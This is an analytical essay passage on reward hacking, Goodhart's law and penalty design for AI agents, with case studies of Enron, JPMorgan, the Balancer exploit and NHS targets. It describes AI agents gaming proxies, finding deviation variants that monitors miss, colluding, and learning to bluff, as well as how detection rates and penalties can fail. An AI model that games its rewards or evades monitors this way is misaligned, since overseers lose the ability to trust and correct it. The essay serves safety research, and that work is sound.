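When a proxy omits features, its errors depend on true value almost by construction, because the system raises its score by using up whatever the proxy ignores. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such omissions lead to unlimited loss. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and can change them only through a robot. More of any attribute is better, but resources limit which combinations are possible. The robot's proxy includes some of the attributes and omits at least one.

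Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best combination is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and its proxy rewards only revenue and engagement. The system may pass close to the best combination, but if no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each rewarded attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, which is less than at the start.

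In this case the loss stops at zero diversity and zero well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction makes the state impossible or unacceptable. This holds, for example, when each attribute brings steadily smaller benefits per unit of resources as it increases. Second, an omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any level of value, however bad, the robot ends up at or below that level if the minimum for that attribute is low enough, whatever algorithm the robot uses. A framework that keeps every attribute above a fixed minimum therefore also limits the loss.

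They also show that a person can avoid the loss by checking the state of the world at regular intervals and either giving the robot a new proxy or switching it off. Each proxy rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. Close to the current state, any gain in this proxy is also a gain in true value. At the complaints desk from earlier, where value was minutes spent replying multiplied by minutes spent checking, the retailer would reward replies until the agent divided its time equally, and then stop or change the reward.

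This solution depends on several conditions. The robot must not waste resources, because a robot that might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain is safest switched off from the start. It must change the world slowly enough for the next update to come in time, and it must not interfere with the updates. The person must also see the omitted attributes well enough to know which matter most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process reaches the best possible state if the robot can also hold every omitted attribute constant between updates. They acknowledge that this is hard when nobody has a full list of the attributes.

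Including every attribute would not be enough either. Cross and colleagues report a 2026 criticism by Neth that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out. Cross and colleagues therefore study proxies that reward every attribute but weigh them wrongly. Suppose an agent divides ten units between two goods, and people value the first twice as highly as the second. An agent with the weights reversed puts all ten units into the second good, which is worth 10 to people instead of a possible 20. The proxy still gives some protection, because the agent raises any attribute it can raise without lowering another. How much people can lose depends on the worst combination of attributes that meets this condition.

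### Proxies that can never mislead

A proxy is safe however hard the system optimises if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a proxy "unhackable" and prove that almost none exist when the system can use any policy, including policies that choose at random. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is constant, so that either the proxy gives no guidance or every policy is equally good.

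The standard is so strict because a policy's expected return is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by how often the policy takes that action. A proxy can therefore rank all the individual actions correctly but rank mixtures of them wrongly. Suppose the complaints agent can ignore a complaint, partly fix it or fully fix it. These actions have true values of 0, 1 and 2, and earn 0, 1.9 and 2 points. An agent that fully fixes 80% of complaints and ignores the rest earns an average of 1.6 points per complaint and delivers an average value of 1.6. If it switches to partly fixing every complaint, its average points rise to 1.9 but the average value falls to 1.

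If the agent could only choose one action and repeat it, the same proxy would be unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite. Restricting what a system can do can therefore make an otherwise exploitable proxy safe.

A proxy can be hackable without doing any harm. In the example, an agent that maximises its points fixes every complaint, which is what the retailer wants. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker definition that is closer to what a designer needs to know. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to show that a method of correcting rewards can rule out such a decline. If a proxy meets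 this weaker standard, full optimisation does at least as well as the base policy, but the true reward may still fall at some point during optimisation.

### Do real frameworks meet these assumptions?

Independence is the least realistic assumption. Splitting tickets earns the complaints agent undeserved points and takes time away from fixing problems, so the error and the low value have a common cause. Kwa and colleagues also say independence seems to fail in practice. The formulas for independent errors therefore probably underestimate the loss from many exploits.

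Unlimited payoffs are rare. The complaints agent can refund at most £50 at a time to a finite number of customers. Kwa and colleagues note that a language model with a limited input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, the size of the loss depends on whether errors look heavy-tailed over the range the system can reach, and on how bad the worst case within that range is.

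Designers can also limit the reward directly, which prevents the heavy-tailed failure but may introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if the agent's reward stops changing beyond some level of profit or loss, it has no reason to keep a loss from growing past that level.

Heavy tails may also arise after deployment, when a system changes the environment in which people measure it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender that shifts its user's tastes, and a test that underestimates how addictive the content is. Across 100,000 settings, the test results had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the setting with the best test result scored 986 on the true goal, while the best setting scored 56,539. They say this simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, and they call their suggestion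 that such feedback loops produce heavy tails speculative.

Designers have the most control over the assumption about reachability. The theorems about strong optimisation assume that the system can reach every option, or at least that every option is possible at the start. In the railway example, a mechanical lock that stopped both switches from turning the trains at once would make the crash unreachable. The same agent, with the same values, would then choose the setting people like best. But if the agent can break the lock, the crash is reachable again, and the uniform error is as large as before.

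### Is harm the default?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI should expect the strong form of Goodhart's law. They claim that a trained system almost never fully satisfies its objective, because the model cannot represent the perfect solution exactly, the training data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best available model. The objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want. Some gap between intention and behaviour is therefore unavoidable.

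Maier and colleagues then apply the results of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. The strong form occurs unless the gap has a thinner tail than the true goal. They consider a thinner tail unlikely, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in many ways that its objective does not rule out, and they call the strong form a "plausible default". Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early.

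The argument makes a good case that some gap is unavoidable and that its tail is hard to measure, but it does not show that the tail is heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and the 2e bound shows that an unavoidable gap can be harmless if it is small everywhere. Not knowing how heavy the tail is gives us a reason for caution, but it does not make the worst case the most likely.

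The claim about the breaking point is stronger, but it also has limits. The retailer cannot write down everything it wants, but it can phone customers and ask whether their problems were fixed. If it does this while gradually increasing the optimisation pressure, it can notice when true value starts to fall. It learns much less from these calls about pressures it has not yet tried, and the calls come too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

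## How are rules and penalties supposed to make good behaviour pay, and how much error can they carry?

A designer who cannot make a reward accurate for every action can penalise the actions that the reward wrongly encourages. The complaints agent would stop splitting tickets if the penalty for each split were larger than the points gained from it. The theory behind such penalties comes from the economics of crime, and several research groups now want to apply it to AI agents.

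### The rational offender

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects more from it than from spending his time in some other way. Let Y be his income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, p the probability of conviction, and U the value he places on any sum. The expected value of the offence to him is then

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

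A risk-neutral person, who cares only about average outcomes, will obey the law if p × f is larger than his *deviation gain*, the amount he gains by departing from the prescribed behaviour, before any penalty. In this model, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The model is attractive for AI because a designer does not have to change what an agent wants. The designer still has to know enough about the agent to choose a penalty it will try to avoid.

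Becker's main question was how many offences a society should let go unpunished, given that police, courts and prisons cost money. Becker notes that if deterrence were all that mattered, the state could raise the chance of conviction close to 1 and set the punishment above the offender's gain. But catching people is expensive, and a risk-neutral offender responds only to the chance of conviction multiplied by the fine (p × f). The cheapest policy is therefore to catch very few offenders and punish them very heavily. A fine of 12,500 with a 1% chance of conviction deters such an offender as much as a fine of 250 with a 50% chance.

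The cheap policy is much harder to check. If an offender gains 100 by deviating, the first policy fails when the true chance of conviction is below 40%, and the second when it is below 0.8%. It takes about 100 trial offences to estimate a 50% rate to within 10 percentage points, but about 9,500 to estimate a 1% rate to within 0.2 points. The cheap policy also relies on the offender's attitude to risk. Becker cites estimates that seven serious crimes in the United States usually responded more to the probability of punishment than to its size, which in his theory means that offenders like risk. A designer who does not know how an AI agent treats risk cannot assume that a rare, huge penalty will work as well as a frequent, moderate one.

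### Why not rely on training?

Pierucci and colleagues distrust trained values more than most. They describe experiments in which researchers trained agents to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing it at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and still ran skilfully to the end. Their goal had matched the intended one only under training conditions. Pierucci and colleagues also worry that a capable agent may disregard its trained rules when breaking them is useful, and that agents that behave well alone may collude when they meet. Guilt and concern for reputation help people follow formal rules. AI systems may have no reliable equivalent, so Pierucci and colleagues want penalties that work without one.

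*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) raises a narrower worry, that training can itself reward bad behaviour. If people rate a persuasive wrong answer above an admission of uncertainty, a system trained on their ratings learns to bluff. Agarwal and colleagues say a system has an "incentive" to bluff if training makes bluffing more likely, whether or not the system thinks about rewards.

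The other two proposals depend less on distrust. *Alignment as Institutional Design* calls training on human feedback indispensable for now but aims to rely on it less. Törnberg argues that even good individual models would not be enough, because the results of many agents working together also depend on the rules that govern their interactions.

### A penalty larger than any gain

Pierucci and colleagues start with a group of agents and a prescribed action for each. They write Δuᵢ for what agent i would gain by departing from its prescribed action while all the others comply. Their condition for the sanction S is

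S > max Δuᵢ

where the maximum covers every agent and every possible deviation. An agent that deviates gains at most max Δuᵢ and loses S, so it ends up worse off than if it had complied. A framework under which no agent gains by departing from the prescribed behaviour is called *incentive-compatible*.

They would apply such sanctions through what they call a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In one version, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. One program compares the agents' logged actions and messages with a machine-readable list of rules, and another imposes the penalties. Good behaviour can restore an agent's standing. The simplest graph has only two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose. However, it treats a minor pricing anomaly like systematic market manipulation,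 and an aggressive agent may decide that breaking the rules is worth an occasional suspension. The version with four standings has at least 18 settings, so its designers have more chances to make a mistake.

Pierucci and colleagues argue that this approach scales better than inspecting the agents. Among 1,000 agents there are 499,500 pairs that might behave badly together, whereas the designers need to verify the graph only once and can then monitor 1,000 agents. But they would have to verify, among other things, that sanctions exceed what agents gain by deviating, and those gains depend on what the agents can do. A graph that passed the check may therefore fail it if a more capable agent joins or an existing one receives a new tool.

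The condition also covers only agents that deviate alone. Suppose a seller gains 100 by raising its price alone, while two sellers gain 300 each by raising their prices together. A sanction of 150 deters a seller that expects the other to comply, but not one that expects the other to raise its price too. Pierucci and colleagues want compliance to be each agent's best choice whatever the others do, but their proof shows only that it is best when the others comply. Since collusion is one of their main concerns, they would also need to calculate what groups gain by deviating together.

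### Auditors respond to incentives too

Someone has to detect the deviations, and that work has its own costs and rewards. Agarwal and colleagues model two AI agents: a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to send an answer for a thorough check. The solver receives a reward r_A if its answer passes the check or nobody checks it, and a lower reward r_M if the check shows that it misbehaved. Misbehaving also brings it an extra gain, Ω. The solver does better by behaving if

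P(audit) × (r_A − r_M) > Ω

This is Becker's condition, with the lost reward as the fine.

The auditor earns r_catch for catching misbehaviour, pays r_audit for every check, and loses r_fp for each false alarm. If the solver always behaves, checking only costs the auditor, so it stops. Once it stops, misbehaving pays, and then checking pays again. The two can balance only if each chooses at random, at rates that leave the other with no reason to prefer either option:

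P(audit) = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

P(aligned) = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose the solver gains 100 by misbehaving and loses 250 if caught. The auditor then checks 40% of answers. If the auditor gains 10 for each catch but loses 1 for each check and 2 for each false alarm, the solver behaves 75% of the time. Doubling the solver's penalty to 500 cuts the share of answers checked to 20%, but the solver still behaves 75% of the time. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch from 10 to 40 would increase that to about 93%.

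Agarwal and colleagues point out that training would not generally settle at this balance, so they add a controller that continually adjusts both agents' rewards in response to results. It is meant to keep them near the state in which the solver behaves and the auditor rarely needs to check. They have trained a small coding system this way. In the basic model, checks are always correct, which is much easier to arrange for code than for, say, medical advice.

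### Costs inside one system, and rules for many

*Alignment as Institutional Design* proposes creating incentives for good behaviour inside a single AI system. Designers would divide the system into five modules, for exploration, reasoning, knowledge, rules and adaptation, which would compete for computing resources. If the exploration module helped invent a plausible falsehood, the knowledge module would detect a conflict with its stored facts, and the modules responsible would lose resources. People would choose the modules, set the initial strength of the links between them, and watch for warning signs, such as the rules module losing nearly all its resources.

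The paper acknowledges that the modules might settle on bland, noncommittal answers, which carry no penalty for any of them. It argues that because no institution is perfect, designers should try to ensure that misalignment is penalised, easy to detect and possible to correct. It does not specify how large the penalties must be.

Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions that govern large populations of AI agents. They include making access to shared benefits depend on contributions, allowing appeals against decisions, and keeping human authority over the population's goals. His example is MoltJournal, a scientific journal he runs for AI agents. An operator, the person or organisation behind an agent, earns credits when the agent reviews other papers and spends them when the agent submits its own. This rule creates a new proxy, since agents could earn credits by colluding or writing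 superficial reviews. Törnberg suggests reviewing the reviews. He treats his principles as hypotheses because rules developed for people may not work on AI agents, and he wants researchers to test them on matched populations of agents.

### A 20-point mistake about detection

Suppose a deviation gains an agent 100, the fine is 250, and the designers believe they catch the deviation half the time. The expected fine is 125, so the agent complies. Now suppose the agent finds another way to carry out the same deviation that monitors catch only 30% of the time. The expected fine falls to 75, and the agent gains 25 on average each time it deviates. If it chooses whatever pays best, it goes from never deviating to always deviating.

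The switch happens at a detection rate of 100 ÷ 250, or 40%.

| Detection rate | Expected fine | Average net gain from deviating | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 125 | −25 | Over 200 |
| 40% | 100 | 0 | Over 250 |
| 30% | 75 | +25 | Over 333 |
| 5% | 12.5 | +87.5 | Over 2,000 |
| 0% | 0 | +100 | No fine is enough |

The fine of 250 is larger than the gain of 100 in every row, so the framework always meets Pierucci and colleagues' condition as written. They list monitoring as a requirement of their approach, but their formula doesn't include the probability of detection. When detection is uncertain, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection has to exceed the gain for each deviation separately.

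A framework that deters the deviations its designers tested may therefore fail when an agent searches for others. Suppose the detection rates of different variants follow a bell curve with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Only about 2% of variants then fall below the 40% threshold. But an agent that can tell which variants monitors tend to miss has an even chance of finding a profitable one among 30 variants, and a 90% chance among 100.

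How much error a penalty can tolerate depends on the ratio of the expected penalty to the gain, which is 1.25 here. The designers can overestimate detection by a quarter, or underestimate the gain by a fifth, before compliance stops paying. Smaller errors can also combine to make deviation pay. If detection and the fine actually collected are each 10% lower than planned, the expected fine is 101, and a gain 5% larger than planned is enough to exceed it.

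Designers can improve the ratio without increasing the fine. If a caught agent also has to give back the 100 it gained, deviation stops paying at a detection rate of about 29% instead of 40%, which would be just enough to deter the variant that monitors catch 30% of the time. False alarms weaken deterrence because the agent risks a fine even when it complies. Deterrence depends on how much deviating adds to that risk. If monitors catch 50% of deviations but also penalise 15% of honest work, deviating raises the chance of a fine by only 35 percentage points. This adds 87.5 to the expected fine, less than the gain of 100, so even the original deviation pays.

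### Small gains, large harm

The harm an agent does can be much larger than its gain. Suppose the complaints agent gains 100 by closing a ticket without reading it, and the ticket reports that a heater is leaking carbon monoxide. The variant is worth only 25 to the agent on average, but someone may die. Becker treats the harm from an offence and the offender's gain as separate quantities, and defines the net damage to society as the harm minus the gain. The two may be similar in size for theft, since the thief gains what the victim loses, but they are almost unrelated for the unread ticket.

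This suggests basing the penalty on the harm. If the harm is 10,000 and the chance of detection is 50%, a fine of 20,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. A gain of 100 would then be worth the risk only if the chance of detection fell below 0.5%, so the designers could overestimate that chance almost a hundredfold without changing the agent's choice. Pierucci and colleagues describe their sanction as a correction of this kind, which makes an agent bear the costs it imposes on others, but their condition requires only that the sanction exceed the agent's gain.

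However, large fines make false alarms expensive. If monitors wrongly penalise 1% of honest work, a fine of 20,000 costs an honest agent an average of 200 per ticket. An agent that earns less than that per ticket would be better off refusing the work. The designers also have to foresee the harm, which can be as hard as foreseeing the gain.

### Actions that nobody listed

To set a penalty above the largest deviation gain, a designer has to know that gain, but can calculate it only for deviations that someone has thought of. Suppose the retailer lists ten ways the complaints agent could misbehave. The most profitable is ticket splitting, worth 60 points a day. Monitors catch it half the time, so the retailer sets the penalty at 150. The agent then discovers that it can mark customers' email addresses as invalid, which stops them from reopening tickets and earns it 400 points a day. Nobody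 monitors for this, because it was not on the list. The retailer has therefore underestimated the gain and overestimated the chance of detection.

A longer list would still have gaps, for the reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give for incomplete contracts. A human clerk who disabled customers' addresses could hardly defend himself by saying that no rule forbade it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can likewise connect an incomplete contract with the norms around it.

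A framework could also include a general rule, such as a penalty for anything a reasonable supervisor would reject. That would cover unlisted actions, but someone would still have to notice and judge them, and the penalty would be harder for the agent to predict. Pierucci and colleagues prefer explicit rules that a program can check, which are more predictable but don't cover unlisted actions. They suggest that researchers could stress-test the graphs for loopholes, such as standings with too little monitoring.

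### Tasks that nobody measures

Rewards can also create deviation gains. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show this with a worker who divides his attention between two tasks, only one of which his employer can measure. Their model has these parts:

- The worker's personal cost depends only on his total effort. It is lowest at some amount above zero, because he does not mind working up to a point.
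- He receives a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured performance.
- The employer gets nothing of value if the unmeasured task receives no attention.

If α is zero, the worker puts in the total effort he prefers and does not mind how he divides it, so he is willing to follow the employer's instructions. If α is above zero, he can raise his pay without working harder by moving effort from the unmeasured task to the measured one. He therefore ends up putting no effort into the unmeasured task, and the employer gets nothing. A fixed wage is therefore the best contract, even if the worker does not mind risk.

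At the complaints desk, the value of ten minutes' work was the minutes spent replying multiplied by the minutes spent checking. An agent on a fixed reward could follow an instruction to divide its time equally, which would give a value of 25. A bonus of a hundredth of a point per minute of replying would lead the agent to spend all ten minutes replying, reducing the value to zero, just as a bonus of ten points would. The retailer can't penalise neglect if no monitor can tell whether the agent checked a refund, and the more the retailer rewards fast replies, the more the agent gains by neglecting its checks.

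The result is less extreme when the tasks are not perfect substitutes. If the best plan includes some of both tasks and the worker does not mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

α = Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)

Here Bₘ and Bᵤ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Cₘᵤ is how much harder extra work on one task makes further work on the other, and Cᵤᵤ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. Suppose Bₘ and Bᵤ are both 1. If the ratio in brackets is 0.8, because the tasks compete for attention, the best bonus is 0.2. If it is −0.5, because doing one task makes the other easier, the best bonus is 1.5.

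Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why contracts for home improvements seldom reward builders for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. They argue that commercial construction contracts often do because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

They also suggest giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that neither can neglect one kind for the other. With AI agents, the retailer should be able to do this easily by running one agent that replies and another that checks refunds for a fixed reward. But a fixed reward works in the model only because the worker is willing to do some work without a bonus and to follow instructions when his pay does not depend on them. An AI agent would have to get that willingness from its training.

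### Penalties that run out

A penalty cannot take more from an agent than the agent has to lose. Suppose the worst thing the retailer can do to the complaints agent is switch it off, and the agent expects to earn 400 more points before it is replaced. If monitors catch 30% of deviations, the threat deters only gains below 120 points. To deter a gain of 100, they must catch more than 25%. A gain of 1,000 would be worth taking even if they caught every deviation. The largest gain the threat can deter also shrinks as the replacement date approaches, because the agent has fewer points left to lose.

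When penalties are limited, designers cannot follow Becker's cheap policy of rare detection and heavy punishment. They also could not collect the fine of 20,000 for the unread ticket from an agent with 400 points to lose.

The limit may be especially low for AI agents. Törnberg notes that people can copy, replace or reconfigure them, and that changing identities make sanctions harder to enforce. An agent that can return under a new name loses only what it must give up to get that name. If 1,000 copies share a goal, each may accept deletion as long as its deviation benefits the others.

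Törnberg would therefore hold the operators responsible. A company has money and a reputation to lose, so the limit on penalties is much higher. But a fine on the company affects the agent only if the company can control the agent, so the company still has to solve the original problem of getting the agent to behave well.

During training, developers can set a penalty at any size, because it only has to change the system's future behaviour. But training can penalise only the deviations that the system tries and that are detected.

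### When no deviation pays much

Designers can rarely make every deviation unprofitable, so they might instead limit how much an agent can gain from any deviation. A framework is *approximately incentive-compatible*, to within ε, if no agent can gain more than ε, after expected penalties, by departing from the prescribed behaviour. The framework in the example is incentive-compatible to within 25 if the best available deviation is the variant that monitors catch 30% of the time.

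This guarantees that an agent gives up at most 25 by complying, but an agent that always takes the best option will still deviate for any gain above zero. The guarantee also doesn't limit the harm from deviating. The 2e bound for accurate proxies did, because the agent's score stayed close to the true value of every action. With the fine of 250, the two can be far apart. Closing the ticket about the heater is worth 25 to the agent, but its true value is about −10,000.

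A small ε is useful when something else deters deviation. If finding the variant takes effort that the agent values at 30, a single use, which gains 25, is not worthwhile. Two uses are, because the agent has to search only once, and 10,000 uses would gain 250,000. The relevant gain is therefore the total over every use the agent will make of the variant. More capable systems will probably also find such variants with less effort, so a framework that was safe because searching was hard may not stay safe.

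An unwillingness to break rules works differently, because it can apply to every use of the variant. An agent that disliked each violation as much as losing 30 points would comply even if it already knew about the variant and could use it 10,000 times.

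## What happened when people searched hard for flaws in human institutions?

People with enough to gain have often searched for design errors in the rules they work under. Examples include electricity traders in California, someone who attacked a cryptocurrency exchange in 2025, and managers in the English health service. The traders and the attacker took money that the rules' designers never meant them to have. The managers cheated too, but many patients did get treated sooner, so rules can be exploited and still achieve much of their purpose.

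### Enron's trades in California, 2000–01

California opened a competitive wholesale electricity market in 1998. It worked well at first but ran into trouble in spring 2000, according to *Enron and the California Energy Crisis* (Nix, Decker and Wolf, 2022). The grid operator, California ISO, asked traders to schedule their power a day ahead and again an hour ahead. If the schedules would overload a line, traders using it paid a congestion charge, and California ISO passed the money to anyone who scheduled power in the opposite direction. This was meant to relieve the overload before any power flowed.

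California ISO's design error was to pay for schedules whether or not the power moved. A trader could schedule an export against the congestion, collect the payment, and cancel the export after the hour-ahead market closed. The energy company Enron earned $54,000 this way on three days in June and July 2000, according to California ISO's *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2003). California ISO banned the practice on 21 July and saw no more of it, but in 2003 traders could still do much the same with other types of schedule.

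In a strategy they called "Death Star", Enron's traders scheduled power in a circle, out of California on one line and back in on another. Enron's lawyers wrote in a memo quoted by CBS News that this earned money "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion". In "wheel-out", traders scheduled power across a line that was out of service, because the software could not reject such schedules. In "Get Shorty", they sold backup capacity a day ahead, sometimes without having any, and bought it back more cheaply an hour ahead.

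| Strategy | Enron's estimated gain | Other traders' estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled exports | $54,000 | None confirmed |
| Death Star | $5.3 million | $16.2 million |
| Wheel-out | $323,000 | $6.3 million |
| Get Shorty | $5.1 million | $54.5 million |

The Death Star figures are the least certain. California ISO's analysts often could not tell a circular schedule from a genuine one. The ISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) put Enron's gain at about $2.8 million, but its *Addendum to October 4, 2002 Report* (2003) revised the results.

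The gains in the table add up to about $88 million, a tiny part of the $45 billion that NS Energy reported as the cost of the crisis. California ISO warned that its estimates left out several practices, including withholding power to raise prices. *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), a report by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, concluded that an imbalance of supply and demand, flawed market design and inconsistent rules had made the manipulation possible.

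The utility Southern California Edison warned FERC about some of the ploys in August 2000, but regulators did little for months, according to Los Angeles Times' *FERC Told by Edison of Market Rigging by Enron* (2002). California ISO banned some practices by notice and changed its rules to discourage others. FERC's staff later found that many of the strategies had violated anti-gaming clauses already in the market's rules, and recommended making companies give up the profits. In Los Angeles Times' *Did Enron Trading Ploys Cross Line?*, the head of an industry group defended most of the strategies as "pure arbitrage" and pointed out that California ISO had never defined an acceptable scheduling error.

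### JPMorgan's power-plant bids, 2010–12

A power plant can lose money if the grid operator tells it to run and the market price turns out to be low. California ISO, the state's main grid operator, therefore topped up a plant's revenue when that revenue fell short of the plant's own bid. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) explains that the payments were meant to let every plant California ISO told to run recover at least its start-up and minimum running costs.

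The formula for the top-up contained an error. One term measured how much a plant actually produced of the extra output it had sold a day ahead, above its minimum level. If the plant produced none of that extra output, the term was zero. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a zero largely removed the deduction that a very low bid would otherwise have caused, and it let the owner collect both market revenue and the full price for the same minimum output. The rules also let owners price that minimum output at up to twice its estimated cost.

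A subsidiary of the bank JPMorgan controlled two gas-fired units in Southern California that cost more to run than the market usually paid. It tried various bids for eight months and lost money. In September 2010 it began bidding the first 91 megawatts at about $90 per megawatt-hour, twice the cost, and everything above that at −$30, offering to pay buyers to take it. The average price over a full output of about 225 megawatts was only about $18.50, below the usual market price of $30 to $35, so the software accepted the bid. JPMorgan then bought back the extra output in the next day's market, the unit ran at its minimum, and the term in the formula became zero.

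On 22 September, one unit earned about $72,000 from the market and cost $107,000 to run. A top-up of $160,000 turned the loss of $35,000 into a profit of $125,000. Over six months, the two units made $27 million before fixed costs such as rent. The traders projected that similar bids for all the company's California plants could bring in $1.5 to $2 billion by 2018.

California ISO noticed the bids in January 2011, and in March it asked FERC to approve a corrected rule. JPMorgan then used other strategies. FERC investigated 12 in all and found that the company had begun ten of them while the investigation was under way. One strategy exploited the software's practice of planning only one day at a time. JPMorgan bid −$30 for the last hours of the evening and $999 for the first two hours of the next day. A plant cannot stop instantly, so California ISO had to buy the plant's power while it slowed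 down, at more than 80 times the market price.

The grid operators in California and the Midwest requested five rule changes in response to JPMorgan's bids, four of them as emergencies. In July 2013 the company agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million in alleged profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied any violation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission could act even where the bids broke no specific market rule, because it had a general rule against manipulation.

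If that $125 million was the whole gain, a total payment of $410 million would deter a risk-neutral company only if it expected at least a 30% chance of being caught. In the Los Angeles Times' *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million*, one critic said the settlement "almost feels like the cost of doing business", although California ISO's head of market monitoring disagreed. An existing rule let California ISO pay the market rate instead of the bid price when it needed a plant for reliability. According to California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), this saved $227 million in 2012, more than the profits JPMorgan returned, and almost all of the savings were on JPMorgan's units.

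### A rounding error at Balancer, 2025

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. Depositors put tokens into a pool and receive *pool tokens*, which represent their shares. Traders swap one token for another directly with the pool, at prices set by a formula. According to Verichains' *Balancer Exploit*, the pools in this case were for trading assets with stable exchange rates. The price of a pool token was the pool's computed value divided by the number of pool tokens in circulation.

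The programs calculated in whole numbers of very small units, often a billionth of a billionth of a token. When they converted amounts of different tokens to a common scale, they always rounded down. According to Rekt News' *Balancer*, the programmers wrote in a code comment that the resulting error was "expected to be minimal".

Suppose one unit of token A is worth 1.05 units of token B. A trader asks for 19 units of A, which are worth 19.95 units of B. The program drops the fraction and charges 19, so the pool loses 0.95 of a unit. The loss would also be less than one unit on an order for a billion units, so nobody would notice it. Stealing by collecting these fractions would be impractical, because if a token is worth $1, taking $100 million would require more than 10²⁶ swaps.

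The attacker instead made the pool so small that a fraction of a unit was a large share of it. dk27ss, in *BalancerV2 Rounding Exploit*, places the manipulation at the point where the pool's liquidity approached zero. With invented numbers and some simplification, the attack worked like this:

1. Balancer settled a batch of swaps only at the end, so the attacker could hand in pool tokens before owning them. The attacker hands in 10 million, priced at $1 each, and takes out $10 million of other tokens. About 100 units of value remain in the pool.
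2. The attacker swaps tokens back and forth, underpaying by 0.95 of a unit 50 times. The pool's value falls from 100 units to 52.5, but the number of pool tokens in circulation stays the same. The price of a pool token therefore falls from $1 to 52.5 cents.
3. The attacker buys back 10 million pool tokens for $5.25 million, settles the batch and keeps $4.75 million.

The attacker's 50 underpayments at Balancer are worth almost nothing in themselves, but they nearly halve a price that the program then applies to 10 million tokens. Repetition had a smaller effect in the earlier example of refunds rounded up by half a penny, where it only added up the gains.

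Accounts of the loss differ. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, reported that the attacker took $128.64 million across six blockchain networks in under 30 minutes. Rekt News reported that the attack lasted just over an hour. Trail of Bits, in *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025), put the loss at more than $100 million across nine networks.

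Balancer could no longer pause the exploited pools because the period for doing so had expired, according to *Balancer identifies rounding error as root cause of multi-chain DeFi exploit*. AMBCrypto reported that friendly hackers recovered $33 million and StakeWise, an affected partner, recovered $20 million. The Berachain network changed its software to take back another $12.8 million. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) gives a lower total for the recovered funds, about $45 million.

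Expert review did not prevent the loss. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) write that their firm, OpenZeppelin, had audited earlier versions of the code, which did not contain the flaw. Trail of Bits concluded that following the usual rule for such programs, to round in the exchange's favour, is no longer enough to catch unusual cases.

### Waiting-time targets in England, 2001–05

From 2001, the government gave National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England a yearly rating of zero to three stars. Managers of poorly rated organisations risked public shame and dismissal. The rating combined about 50 targets, a few of which counted most. For example, accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The government wanted to improve performance, above all by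 cutting the long waits that had troubled the service for 40 years.

Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, criticise two assumptions behind the star ratings. The first was that the measured part of performance could stand for the whole, but a hospital could earn three stars while running a dangerously bad clinical service. The second was that managers would do little to game the targets, although much of the data came from the organisations being rated and nobody audited it systematically.

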